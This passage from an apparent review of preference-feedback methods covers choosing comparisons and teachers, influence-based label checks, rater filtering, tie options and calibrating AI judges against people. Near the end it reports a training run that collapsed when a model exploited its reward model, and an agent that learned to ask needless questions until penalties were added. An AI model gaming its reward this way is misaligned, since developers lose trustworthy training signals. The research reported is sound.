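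*RLTHF* (2025) chooses items during training instead. A language model labels everything, and a reward model trained on those labels identifies the items that the language model probably got wrong. People correct only these, and the process repeats. This saves effort, but the reward model may miss mistakes that the language model makes consistently, because it was trained on labels that contain them. Sending people a random sample as well would help catch such mistakes.

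When a comparison does need a person, the developer can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes choosing the comparison and the teacher together. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula, where *k* is a teacher's reliability and *p* the probability that the teacher prefers A, one answer carries this much information about the size of the reward gap:

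$$I = k^2\,p(1-p)$$

| True reward gap | Ordinary teacher (*k* = 1) | Careful teacher (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

On a close pair, the careful teacher's answer is eight times as informative as the ordinary teacher's. On a clear pair it is less informative, because the careful teacher would almost always give the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the gap. Expensive teachers should therefore get the close comparisons.

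According to the review, many such models assume a teacher is equally reliable in every context, although specialists are less reliable outside their own subject. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023) let teachers differ in reliability, expertise and price, and their algorithms choose both when to ask and whom to ask. These algorithms beat the baselines in proof-of-concept tests. For agents that act in steps, the method in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks people only about the actions the agent was least certain about, so nobody has to judge every step of a run.

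### Showing teachers which labels to reconsider

A developer can also try to improve the teachers it has. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how each label affects a reward model's performance on a small set of comparisons that experts have labelled. For a training label *d*, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{expert}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

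where ∇ℓ(*d*) is the gradient of the training loss on that label, ∇*L*<sub>expert</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the expert set, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model fit the experts' judgments worse. If an expert prefers accurate answers to long ones, labels that favour long, inaccurate answers should tend to get positive values.

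The researchers used the method to look for length bias in Anthropic's original data. People reviewed the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful and judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for finding errors but not for reversing labels automatically, since more than half of the labels it flagged were not wrong.

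Min and colleagues tested whether influence could guide a teacher by simulating an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. An algorithm adjusted Bob's weights using the influence of his labels on Alice's set. His agreement with her rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. About 50 expert labels were enough, but the experts' items have to resemble the teacher's. When the expert set came from a different dataset, the method detected biased labels much less reliably.

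For 100,000 comparisons, the calculation took 92 seconds after about 11 hours of preparation. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle, but the method hasn't been tested on people. Bob assessed each quality of an answer exactly as Alice did and differed only in how much he cared about it. A real non-expert may not notice that an answer is wrong, and being told to care more about correctness wouldn't fix that.

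### Using feedback only to guide exploration

Another way to tolerate errors is to give feedback less control over the final behaviour. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots with a method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). People see two situations the robot has reached and choose the one closer to a goal such as an open kitchen cabinet. The robot uses a model trained on these choices to pick a promising situation to explore from. It then returns to that situation, tries random actions and records what happens.

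The robot's policy learns from the robot's own records, not by maximizing people's approval. Every situation the robot reached counts as a goal, and the actions that led there are an example of how to reach it. If a person mistakes the microwave for the cabinet, the robot wastes time near the microwave and learns how to reach it, but it doesn't learn that the microwave is the cabinet. Torne told MIT News in *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that with a learned reward, the agent "would take the reward function too seriously."

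Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 labels from 109 non-experts in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task. The suggested batch of 30 labels took less than two minutes on average. These labels worked better than labels generated from a simple distance formula. They also worked better than 1,670 labels from four people, but the larger group gave more labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more labels. In other simulations, the researchers added large amounts of noise to the feedback, and the robot learned more slowly but still succeeded. Real robots learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels over 20 hours, after five demonstrations.

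Developers could train a shopping agent the same way in a test shop. Customers could say which half-finished purchase looks closer to success, and a program could check whether the final basket contains the right size at the right price. But HuGE needs a goal that software can recognize, so it doesn't help when people disagree about the goal itself, such as whether the agent should have asked before it paid.

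### Removing raters or keeping their disagreement

Weighting and filtering both treat disagreement as a sign of error. Good evidence, including RGPO's results and the filters that removed trolls from chatbot feedback, shows that this can improve a model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering changes many majority verdicts, but that alone does not show an improvement, because the new verdicts may not be better.

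Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested which people the usual filters remove. They needed datasets that kept the answers of known spammers (people who click through tasks without doing them properly), and only two of the 22 they considered did. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 conversations, and quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their working experiences, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

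On the crowd-work survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety data, two of the three filters did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. When the filters removed more than about 5%, they moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters. Keeping everyone is a hard baseline to beat because it automatically classifies 80–85% of people correctly, but the less accurate average ratings are a problem whatever the baseline.

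Most of the real spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, whereas many filters look for answers that seem random. Filters based on agreement can also remove the wrong people. Suppose a majority would call 80% of a set of conversations safe. Someone who clicks "safe" without reading agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A careful reader with stricter standards, who objects to another 30% of the conversations, agrees only 70% of the time, so the filter removes the careful reader first. RGPO's scores also have the weakness that most of the raters with very low reliability had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

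In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate careless raters from those with minority views. Their model assumes one true answer per group of raters and estimates how often each person gives their own group's answer. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one true answer for everybody. However, the simulated groups fit the model's assumptions, whereas real people of the same age or gender often disagree.

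Grouping people by how they vote may work better. In one of the Crowd-PrefRL simulations, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the method could tell the two groups apart by the raters' weights. Later the robot did both well, so the groups stopped disagreeing and the method could no longer separate them.

A developer can also keep the degree of agreement in the training signal by training on every vote, so that a 60–40 split produces a small reward gap. Training only on the majority's choice treats the more popular answer as a unanimous winner and keeps widening the gap. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a related approach for data with only one label per pair. They asked a language model for ten judgments of each pair and required a larger reward gap when more of the judgments agreed: 1 point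 for 10–0, 0.6 for 8–2 and none for 5–5.

They tested the resulting reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many of ten users would prefer each answer. For questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. It makes sense that only the questions with several acceptable answers improved, but the test was small. Another limitation is that ten judgments from one language model reflect how uncertain that model is, which may differ from how much people disagree.

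Coyne's distinction between the roles of raters helps a developer decide when to filter teachers and when to keep their disagreement. If the question is whether the boots are waterproof, the developer should weight teachers by their accuracy on similar questions with known answers. If the question is whether the agent should ask before paying, the developer should remove teachers only for evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as answering faster than anyone could read.

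### Better buttons and repeated questions

A developer can cheaply check how consistent teachers are by showing each of them a few comparisons twice, with the order of the two runs reversed the second time. Repeating 10 comparisons in every 200 raises the cost by 5%. Ten repeats are too few to judge one person's consistency, because someone who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run could easily repeat only six or seven of them. Across 40 teachers, however, the 400 repeats would measure average self-consistency to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two versions of the instructions.

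Developers can also let raters call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers with that option. Among the five raters in the final analysis, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Without the tie option, many of these mild differences would have become opposite preferences. When both raters picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had excluded a sixth rater for agreeing with the others at a rate of 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest, which is a small difference to justify excluding someone.

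A tie can mean several things, so separate buttons are better:

| Button | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both good | Train the two rewards to be equal, or let the agent offer both options |
| Both bad | Reject both runs and collect a better one |
| Can't tell | Send the comparison to a specialist or show more of the run |

Standard DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so a developer using it would have to drop the ties or change the loss function. The "both bad" answers would still be valuable because they record that the teacher found neither option acceptable, which a comparison alone doesn't show.

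### Checking AI judges against people

If AI judges supply most of the labels, a small sample of human labels is needed to keep them accurate. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that treating a biased judge's labels as human ones can make the learned reward differ from what people want. But the human labels may be too few to use alone. If one model wins every comparison in a small sample, for example, the Bradley–Terry estimate of its advantage is infinite. *DIAL* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from AI judges. In tests, its estimates remained good even when the human samples were so small that estimates from human labels alone often did not exist.

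An AI judge that agrees with people today may not agree with them next month. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which at least three people and the AI judge score the same sample. The judge passes if its score falls within the normal spread of the human scores, and it passed every week of a large online test. That spread widens when people disagree, so the check is weakest on the hardest material. Reading the samples revealed faults that the agreement scores did not show, and the team then revised the guidelines for both people and judges.

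Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes such checks during training in detail. Every two weeks, the company collected new human labels on answers from its latest model and comparable models, using 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair of answers, both overall and on nine qualities such as correctness, coverage and focus. The reference label was the average of the three people who agreed most. If each prompt supplies one pair, each round requires 1,000 to 1,500 judgments, which would cost roughly $670 to $1,000 at $0.67 each, although rating nine qualities would cost more.

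Coverage mattered most to people when they judged early, weaker versions of the model, but as the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Perhaps later answers nearly all covered the question, so people chose between them on other grounds. Reflection AI periodically adjusted its AI judge to the new labels. At the end, the judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM-5.2, and Beam won 56.3% when human raters judged. This close match is a good sign, particularly because an earlier version of the training had collapsed when the model learned to exploit its reward model, but one matching average doesn't show that the judge was right about individual answers.

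Some of the agent's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. To fix this, the company added automatic penalties for needless questions and similar tricks. It also used the human labels to set the size of each penalty, based on how often they showed that the automatic detector was right.

New labels alone can't show whether the answers or the raters have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that users may think a model has got worse because their own standards have risen. A developer could check for this by including the same set of old answers in every batch. If people now mark down a purchase they approved in the spring, their standards have changed and the AI judge needs updating.
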